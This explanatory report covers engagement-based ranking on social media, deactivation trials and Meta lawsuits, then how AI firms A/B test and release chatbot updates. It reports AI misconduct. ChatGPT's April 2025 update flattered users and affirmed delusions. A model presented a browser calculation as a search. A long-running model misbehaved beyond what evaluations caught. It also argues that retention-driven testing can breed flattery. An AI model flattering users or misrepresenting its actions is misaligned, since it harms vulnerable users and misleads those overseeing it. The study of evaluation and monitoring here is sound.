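In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations.

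| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the reader's or author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. But people liked the political tweets it selected less than those they would have seen in chronological order. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred the ranked ones, so engagement was a poor guide to their preferences for political tweets but not for tweets in general.

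Readers of the ranked tweets reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the happiness, because companies keep the rankings that bring users back.

The participants came from a website for paid online tasks and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally. Rating twenty tweets in a survey is also different from scrolling past them. The effects may not last, either. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on their feelings about political opponents.

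### Paying people to leave Facebook

People's opinions of individual tweets can't show whether using a platform makes them worse off overall. To study that, researchers have paid randomly chosen people to deactivate their accounts.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which some participants left Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left spent less time online and more time with friends and family and watching TV alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarized political views and reported higher well-being. They used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

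These people still valued Facebook. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that participants wanted $180 on average to quit for a month, and that many said they missed it. After a month away, they valued it only $14 to $18 less, a drop of up to a tenth that habit may explain.

In a much larger trial before the 2020 election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users for *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Afterwards, they asked everyone how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

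The longer break from Facebook improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the study's many outcomes. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in a review they cite improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

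Participants who used Facebook less spent most of the saved time on other phone apps, and those who used Instagram less spent all of it that way. The trial therefore mostly compared these platforms with other apps rather than with life offline. If those apps have similar effects, the trial would understate the harm of heavy phone use.

An average of 0.060 could also come from an effect of 0.6 on a tenth of users and none on the rest. The Facebook effect appeared larger among people over 35, and the Instagram effect among women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance. The trial included only adults, so it provides no direct evidence about teenagers.

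Even if quitting Facebook does affect well-being, an ordinary A/B test would be unlikely to detect one feature's share of that effect. If a feature accounted for a hundredth of the 0.060 standard deviations, detecting its effect would take about 44 million survey responses per group, by the usual rule of thumb (16 ÷ 0.0006²). The same feature's effect on clicks or viewing time could be obvious within days.

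### What Meta's own research found

In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favor what it called "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and conversations between friends. It then surveyed 100,000 people, some with the new feed and some in a holdout group that had gone six months without it. Cunningham and colleagues, citing internal documents, report that the survey found no difference in general well-being. In another test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. By these measures, the change did users little good or harm on average.

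Other internal analyses found that highly engaging posts about politics and health tended to be low quality. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". In 2021 the company said many users did not want "politics and fighting" to take over their experience, according to Social Media Today. That year, Facebook stopped treating the likelihood that people would comment on or share a political post as a reason to promote it.

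Facebook also ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen. Carrier Management (2025) describes the study based on a court filing by US school districts suing Meta and other platforms. According to internal documents in the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then ended the research without publishing it and attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

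Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped because the method was flawed. In a fuller reply quoted by LegalReader, he called the study a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and said it had failed. With such effects, people who believe Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better without it because of that belief alone.

This is a serious objection, since people always know whether they have quit. The 2020 election trial reduced the problem by having both groups deactivate for at least a week, but it couldn't rule it out either. The two published trials make Mercury's result plausible, but they don't show that the effect was large or why Meta ended the project.

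The filing also alleges that Meta knew its efforts to increase teenagers' engagement exposed them to more harmful content, and that it blocked tests of safety features that might slow its growth. Stone said the allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, gave the US Senate a similar account, alleging that Meta's lawyers said some studies could not go ahead because having the data would be "risky" for the company, and ruled out analyses that might make its products look harmful. If this is accurate, Meta's lack of evidence on some harms was partly its own choice, and is weak evidence about whether those harms exist.

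### The court cases of 2026

Courts have begun to consider whether platforms are liable for designs that keep people using them. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict came a day after another in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July and disputes the jury's finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, as Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports.

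Most of the later cases ended without a verdict. A Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). In August Meta reached a $17 billion settlement with US states, which cut short a federal trial where Zuckerberg was expected to testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). In October the company settled with another teenager during her trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

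Even a $17 billion settlement doesn't establish whether the claims were true. The Los Angeles verdict, which an appeals court could still overturn, concerned one person's injuries. It is consistent with the small average effects in the deactivation trials, since a product can seriously harm some people while barely affecting most.

### What engagement gets right

People usually have good reasons to return to a product, and those who return more often probably value it more in most cases. Cunningham and colleagues report that the actions that best predict long-term use, such as writing a long comment, saving a post or following its author, tend to take some effort or thought. A company can give these actions more weight than clicks.

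Replacing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one can show users a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources. In 2020 experiments, people with a mostly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months, but the share of posts they saw from these sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The normal feeds also used quality signals, so these results don't show that ranking by engagement alone would filter out untrustworthy sources.

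Much of the evidence of harm also comes from experiments. When researchers in the 2020 election trial analyzed the same data with standard methods that don't use random assignment, their answers were wrong in unpredictable directions. In an experiment, Instagram found that hiding "like" counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. Companies that want to know whether they are harming people need to keep running experiments and measure more than how much people use their products.

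### Asking people what they want

The most direct remedy is for a platform to ask a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?", train a model to predict how others would answer, and use the predictions in its ranking. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were already using such surveys. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions for the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

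Predictions of people's survey answers are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explains only about 4% of the variation. The answers also depend on wording, and "Does this post make you angry?" can get quite different answers from "Would this post make people angry?" On five-point scales, most people choose four or five, so YouTube has offered options running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

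The content people ask for may also have drawbacks. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each participant's twenty or so tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The top ten were happier and less angry than the ones Twitter's ranking had chosen. They were also less partisan, but mainly because tweets from the other political side had disappeared. Hostility toward that side was about as common as before. With only twenty or so tweets per person, the researchers couldn't tell whether people would have welcomed more civil posts from their opponents.

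Platforms can also rate the posts themselves. Google pays people to judge search results, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Some platforms favor posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other, because these posts tend to be higher quality. Instagram excludes some sensational or misleading content from its recommendations, as members of its policy staff explain in Lawfare.

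Dislikes are also useful, though people rarely express them. Facebook trained a model on signals such as users clicking the "X" to hide a post. Using this model to rank posts increased the "worth your time" measure by 3.3% and reduced inflammatory viral posts by 8% to 10%.

The known losses in engagement are modest. The quality measures at Facebook and YouTube reduced use by half a percent or less at first, and seem to have increased it in the long run. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was linked to better retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

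*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) suggests that X could limit the spread of reactive posts without losing engagement overall. Its proposed filter is based on the type of engagement a post is likely to get, so X wouldn't have to decide which posts are false. X would still need to test this on its own users.

If a remedy raises retention enough to make up for any use it loses, a company can adopt it without changing its goals. The decision is harder when a change makes people better off but permanently reduces how much they use the product. A company that judges every test by use will reject such a change. To keep it, managers would have to decide in advance how much use they would give up for, say, a 1% rise in the share of posts that people call worth their time.

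Companies still have to make this decision when they leave the choice to users, because few people change their settings. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a 2023 court case, only 0.72% of people hid "like" counts when they had to turn the option on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

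## How have AI companies taken up these methods?

AI companies now test changes on randomly chosen users and update their products every few days, much as online shops and social networks do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has bought the company that supplied its testing software. OpenAI also argues that releasing AI in steps makes it safer. This argument resembles the one for small software releases, but a chatbot update is harder to keep small, monitor and undo than a change to a checkout button.

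### Buying the tools

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, a Seattle company that sells software for A/B tests and feature flags. Bloomberg put the price at $1.1 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI buys analytics startup Statsig and makes its founder the CTO*. OpenAI was already a customer. In its announcement, *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), OpenAI credits the software with a "central role in how we ship and learn quickly".

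Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, took charge of product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He had spent a decade at Meta, leading engineering for consumer products. His new boss, Fidji Simo, had joined OpenAI earlier in 2025 from the grocery delivery company Instacart, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI buys software testing startup Statsig for $1.1B* (2025). Raji still held the post in October 2026, when Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026) appeared. These careers help explain how the methods reached OpenAI, but they don't show which metrics the company uses. Teams can use the same software to judge a change by the accuracy of the answers or by how long people keep chatting.

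OpenAI updates its products often enough to need such software. Its *ChatGPT release notes* list changes on 14 days in October 2026. Most were new features, and several reached users gradually. OpenAI also releases new models often. GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, according to 9to5Mac, and GPT-6.2 on November 18, 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Including these two, OpenAI released ten numbered versions in 15 months, or about one every seven weeks.

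### Tests on people who use chatbots and coding tools

OpenAI uses "ongoing experiments" to adjust how long its reasoning models think by default before they answer, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The experiments concern the balance between quality and speed, since more thinking time usually gives a better answer but a longer wait. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two GPT-5.2 settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally shortened it for the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want more thorough answers. OpenAI restored that setting 25 days later.

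A user notices a slow answer immediately but may never learn that a slower one would have been right. An experiment that relies on users' reactions therefore tends to give speed too much weight.

Anthropic had a different problem when it tested a price. In April 2026 its website began to show that Claude Code, its coding tool, no longer came with the $20-a-month plan and that the cheapest plan that included it cost $100 a month. Anthropic's head of growth said the company was running a test on about 2% of new signups, and later said that changing the public page had been a mistake. Willison (2026) reports in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* that Anthropic changed the page back within hours.

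The other 98% of new customers were supposed to see no difference, but they could read the same price list and angry posts. Willison, a programmer who teaches people to use Claude Code, wrote that the episode had shaken his trust in Anthropic's pricing. An OpenAI manager used the episode to promote Codex. Comparing the two groups couldn't measure this damage, because the news reached both.

Anthropic has also experimented with the plans that Claude Code writes before it starts a task. One of its engineers said publicly that the company had tried shorter plans on thousands of users, hoping that people would hit their usage limits less often and get equally good results. A user given the strictest version, which limited plans to 40 lines, objected to being experimented on in a work tool. Evidence about Google's chatbot, Gemini, is weaker. Users have reported occasional answers from what seemed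 to be a different model, but they can't tell whether they were in a test.

Some companies test new models with people who know they are testing. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how the company gave a few customers access to Claude Opus 4.6 for several days before launch. This avoids secret testing, and the customers can explain what went wrong. But Anthropic did not choose them at random, so their experience may not resemble that of ordinary users.

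### The case for releasing AI step by step

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". The company releases a system, learns from how people use it, and improves the safeguards for the next one. The case for doing this rests on four premises:

1. AI improves gradually, so today's system is a good guide to the next.
2. Real use reveals problems that tests before release miss.
3. Society adapts better to many small changes than to one large one.
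4. Mistakes made now are small enough to recover from.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, experience with weaker systems would be of little use. OpenAI now expects gradual progress, with AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

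Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that the steps between OpenAI's releases are small enough. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he says that the approach works best when releases are frequent and differ only slightly, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ greatly from earlier ones. Releasing a version every seven weeks doesn't ensure that the differences are small, because a great deal can change in that time. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

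There is good evidence that real use reveals new problems. About two years after opening GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, OpenAI reported that people often misused its models in ways other than those it had feared most. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for long periods. When staff began using it, it misbehaved in ways that the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring from what it had seen, and restored limited access.

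This example supports learning from use, but it weakens the claim that experience with one system is a good basis for predicting how the next will behave, since evaluations designed for earlier models had missed the failures. It also doesn't show that the public has to be involved, because OpenAI learned these lessons from limited, monitored use by its own staff.

In an earlier statement, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand AI and regulate it. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), repeats that society needs to come to terms with each new level of capability and adds that this is not the company's only safety strategy. The premise is reasonable, but releasing in steps helps only if the steps are far enough apart for governments to respond, and legislatures rarely pass a law in seven weeks.

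The most disputed point is whether mistakes are recoverable. OpenAI said in its earlier statement that releasing weaker systems first leaves fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, told Nolan that gradual release could expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone had fixed them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". An opinion piece in The Hill describes an imaginary drug company that sells a medicine with known safety problems so that people can get used to it. According to the piece, nobody would accept this, because drug companies must make a case for safety before they sell to the public.

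The drug analogy is a good argument about who should have to prove what, but it doesn't rule out learning in steps, since drug trials also start with a few people and expand. But the participants in those trials are volunteers who know the risks, and a regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. By that standard, OpenAI's internal trial was closer to acceptable practice than a release to millions of people would have been. In its earlier statement, OpenAI promises to change its plans significantly if the dangers of releasing AI come to outweigh the benefits. In its later one, it suggests that it might offer riskier models only to trusted users.

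In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and released it in stages. Altman now calls that fear "misplaced". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, replied to a similar claim in 2025 that the staged release was itself iterative deployment. He objected to an attitude in which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before slowing down, which he worries OpenAI will adopt. He is right that the absence of harm doesn't show the caution was a mistake. OpenAI didn't know in advance how people would use GPT-2, and waiting delayed the full release by some months.

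### Is a model update like a code change?

Small releases are safe when they reach few people at first, problems are detected quickly, and a rollback undoes the harm. With a chatbot, the first condition is the easiest to meet because the company can give the new version to 1% of users. The other two are harder to meet, and even a tiny edit can have large effects.

Changing a button's label from "Buy now" to "Continue" affects only that button. A line added to a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that the company includes in every conversation, becomes part of the input to every answer, whatever the user asks about. Retraining goes further because it changes the weights, the billions of numbers the model uses to compute every answer. Developers can often predict what a code change will do by reading it, but nobody can predict a chatbot's answers by reading its new weights.

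Knowing which update caused a problem may not explain why it happened. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, so one bad answer isn't evidence of a fault. The company has to compare how often bad answers occur, which requires a way to recognize them.

Automatic monitoring works well when software can detect the problem. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve response length, but monitoring tools had detected a rise in content flags, which mark possible violations of the company's rules. Bad advice and subtle programming errors are harder for software to detect.

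OpenAI has developed a partial remedy that it can use before release. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer, has the new model write a replacement, and counts undesirable behavior in the results. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports tests of this method on about 1.3 million conversations with the users' identities removed. Its predictions of how often each behavior would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were much larger. The method would also have revealed the one new kind of misbehavior that OpenAI found in ChatGPT during the study, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator but presented the calculation as a search.

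The method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A chatbot that answers a billion messages a day could still produce up to 5,000 cases of such behavior daily. The method also replaces only one answer at a time, so it can't show how weeks of conversation with the new model would affect someone.

Outsiders have more trouble running such checks because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the most informative evidence often comes from private conversations that only the AI companies can see. When OpenAI's researchers used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. An outside auditor could therefore get useful but rough estimates.

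A company can easily undo an update when the model runs on its own servers, as o4-mini did. In August 2025 OpenAI also published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. It can't turn off downloaded copies or limit the release to 1% of users. People can also retrain the models to remove their safeguards, so OpenAI's safety statement says that a company should consider such changes before it shares weights. Testing before release matters much more for these models, because a fault found later will remain in every copy whose owner doesn't replace it.

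Even when a company can withdraw a model, doing so may hurt people who have become attached to it. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which was known for its warmth, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model for good on February 13. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, but *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people.

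Some users tried to recreate the model through OpenAI's service for developers, where it was still available. A psychologist quoted in the article said that some users might grieve as they would for a friend. OpenAI gave them 15 days' notice, compared with 90 days for another model, o3, whose retirement it announced that May. Longer notice helps users prepare for the loss, but the company could also reduce the harm by watching for strong attachments while a model is still new.

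### What Anthropic's monitoring missed

Anthropic has twice published explanations of why Claude's answers got worse, and in both cases users noticed before the company had identified the problem.

Complaints about Claude's quality began in August 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults in the systems that ran the models: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. According to a company notice quoted by Willison (2025), one fault affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, and its impact grew from August 29. Anthropic had identified the causes by September 12 (*Model output quality*, 2025).

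The decline at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Suppose, for example, that users normally dislike 10% of answers and a fault spoils 1% of the rest. They would then dislike 10.9%, which could easily happen in an ordinary week. With a randomly chosen comparison group that didn't have the fault, about 18,500 ratings per group would usually suffice to detect the difference. But companies set up such comparisons for changes they know they are making, and these faults were unplanned.

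The second episode, in spring 2026, came from changes that Anthropic made on purpose. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three of them:

| Change to Claude Code | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less thinking by default | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user returns after a break | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
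| An instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

Anthropic's tests of the first change found that Claude became slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and as far as anyone knows the tests were accurate. The mistake was to assume that users would welcome the trade. Most people kept the new default even after Anthropic made the other settings easier to find, so anyone looking only at which settings people used would have thought they were satisfied. But few people change any default, so keeping one is weak evidence of a preference. The people who complained wanted the old default back, though they may not have been typical.

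The second change contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later step of that session, so Claude kept working while losing the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff.

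Two unrelated changes made the bug harder to find. One was an internal experiment on how the system queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it. Feature flags and experiments can put employees on a different version from their customers and keep them from reproducing what customers see. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

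The third change added one line to the system prompt, instructing Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 words in its final response, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the line internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. In one of these, the new line reduced performance by 3%.

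A loss of that size is easy to miss. If Claude solved 70% of the tasks in an evaluation, detecting a drop to 67% would take about 3,700 attempts with each version of the prompt, by the usual rule of thumb, or fewer if both versions were tested on the same tasks. Anthropic also released the line on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone whose code got worse that day had at least two changes to suspect, a problem that small releases are meant to prevent.

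The three changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says detailed reports from users helped it find the causes. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers canceled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make Claude less capable will also get an observation period and a gradual rollout. These steps would probably have caught the harmful instruction sooner, but they would have done less about the default setting, which Anthropic released knowing that it made Claude slightly less capable.

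### Does testing for retention change how models behave?

People cancel when a product gets worse, so a company might use retention as its main measure of a chatbot's quality. Critics warn that this could gradually change the chatbot's character, and they compare launch decisions to natural selection. Each update changes many behaviors, some by accident. If the company keeps only the updates that improve retention, it also keeps whatever behaviors came with them.

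A chatbot could keep its users by giving more accurate answers, but it could also keep them by agreeing with them, ending each answer with a tempting offer to continue, hiding its uncertainty so that they don't try a competitor, or encouraging them to treat it as a friend. Concern grew after an April 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, even though the update's A/B tests had looked good.

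A proponent of the argument concedes that selection through A/B tests is weak, because each test provides only about one bit of information, whether to launch or not. A company that made 300 such decisions a year would get at most 300 bits from them, while training uses vastly more information to set a model's weights. The proponent therefore doubted that A/B tests had shaped models' behavior much by late 2025, but expected their influence to grow.

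The small number of bits means that selection can't build a complicated behavior from nothing. It can still push a simple trait a long way if updates already vary in that trait. Suppose updates make a chatbot more or less flattering at random, with an average change of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. Suppose also that the correlation between this change and the measured effect on retention is only 0.2, and that the company launches the half of its updates with the best retention results. If both effects follow a bell curve, then:

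average change in flattery per launched update = 0.2 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.16 units

One such step is tiny compared with the random differences between updates. But the steps from selection all point the same way, while the random ones partly cancel out:

| Updates tested | Updates launched | Average change from selection | Typical random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | +1.6 | 3.1 up or down |
| 100 | 50 | +8 | 7 up or down |
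| 400 | 200 | +32 | 14 up or down |

After ten launches, luck matters more than selection. After 200, the chatbot has almost certainly become more flattering, even though each decision supplied at most one bit of information.

These figures assume that nobody notices the trend and corrects it. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". This is the kind of habit one would expect if the argument is right, but there is no public evidence that A/B tests caused it, and it could have come from training. The update also shows that a company can act directly against such a habit once it notices it, and a single round of retraining could reverse the effect of many tests.

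AI companies seldom publish their launch criteria, so it is also unclear how much weight they give to retention. It can't be OpenAI's only concern, because the company retired GPT-4o even though the model's remaining users were devoted to it. The danger of rewarding flattery also depends on the product. Programmers often find out quickly whether a coding tool's code runs, so they have good reason to leave a tool that merely flatters them. But someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend may never find out that the advice was bad.

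A company could check for gradual change by asking the current model and one from a year earlier the same questions, then comparing how often each flatters users or discourages them from leaving. Like a long-term holdout, this could reveal the combined effect of hundreds of updates that each looked harmless.

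## Why did ChatGPT's April 2025 update pass its tests?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The update had done well on OpenAI's evaluations, and the users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. But none of these tests measured sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

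Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on May 2, a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

### How OpenAI made and tested the update

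In April 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which received five major updates in its first year. For each update, OpenAI staff test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them in a single model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might score whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

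The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Other changes concerned the model's memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data.

Engineers trained many candidate versions in slightly different ways and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users, and a version that staff called HH clearly won. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

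| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Good |
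| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

Staff call the last check a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH did too much to keep conversations going and gave too much praise.

OpenAI's account and the Times's differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. Either way, OpenAI knew that experienced testers had doubts, and it launched HH because users had responded well.

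### Three days to find the fault

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce ChatGPT's flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

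Fast release is supposed to make quick fixes possible. OpenAI partly fixed the update about three days after releasing it, with a prompt change that helped users before the slower rollback was complete. The company also published a detailed explanation, which Willison (2025) compares to a good report on a service outage.

The release could have been more gradual. OpenAI describes two days of monitoring that began only after everyone had the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it might have delayed the discovery. The small group in the A/B test had already used HH without raising an alarm, and the flattery became obvious when many people could publicly compare the answers they received.

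The rollback also restored a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI went back to GG, a late-March update and one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Going back further would have removed GG's improvements in math, science and coding. A trained model has no feature flags for turning off one change and keeping the rest, although a line in the system prompt can sometimes suppress an unwanted behavior.

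GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year. Nine went to the hospital and three died. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of the crises would have happened anyway, but the cases do show that OpenAI was missing important information. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. One of the first signs had come in March, before HH existed, when people e-mailed Altman to say that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

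### What went wrong in the review

The simplest failure was that OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though the company's guidelines for the model included avoiding sycophancy and its researchers were studying related problems. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. With such a test as a guardrail, OpenAI would probably have stopped HH before any user saw it. Adding a test like this takes little work, but it catches only harms that someone has already thought of.

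OpenAI also found that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. It believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. Training favors the answer with the higher weighted average, and each of three changes moves 15% of the total weight from the primary signal to approval.

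| Changes included | Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.00 | 6.00 |
| Any one | 15% | 7.70 | 6.45 |
| Any two | 30% | 7.40 | 6.90 |
| All three | 45% | 7.10 | 7.35 |

A team that tested each change separately would find that training still favored candid answers by a wide margin. Training favors flattery only when all the changes are combined. OpenAI did test the combined model before launch, so this interaction would have done little damage if one of those tests had measured sycophancy.

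The third failure was to use approval as the criterion. Nothing suggests that the A/B test was badly run. It measured whether people liked HH and came back to it, and they did. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed "short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help with users who tire of flattery, as many did within days, but less with someone who returns every day because the chatbot confirms a delusion, since that person would score well on long-term retention. A small test would also have been unlikely to detect rare crises, even if OpenAI had been counting them.

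Finally, OpenAI trusted its metrics over its testers, which Willison considers the biggest mistake. The testers had noticed a trait that none of the metrics covered, so the A/B test results could not prove them wrong. Companies that run many experiments have good reason to distrust their experts' predictions about which ideas will improve a metric, but OpenAI's testers weren't predicting what users would like.

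OpenAI could not block every update that somebody disliked, and it hasn't published how often its testers' doubts prove right. But it could have followed up their doubts about HH by measuring how often it flattered users. Suppose the old version did so in 10% of its answers and HH in 20%. Raters would need to read only about 200 answers from each version to detect the difference, by the usual rule of thumb (16 × 0.1275 ÷ 0.1²). They would have to agree on what counts as flattery, but a rough definition would probably have been enough, since users noticed the change immediately.

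### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them?

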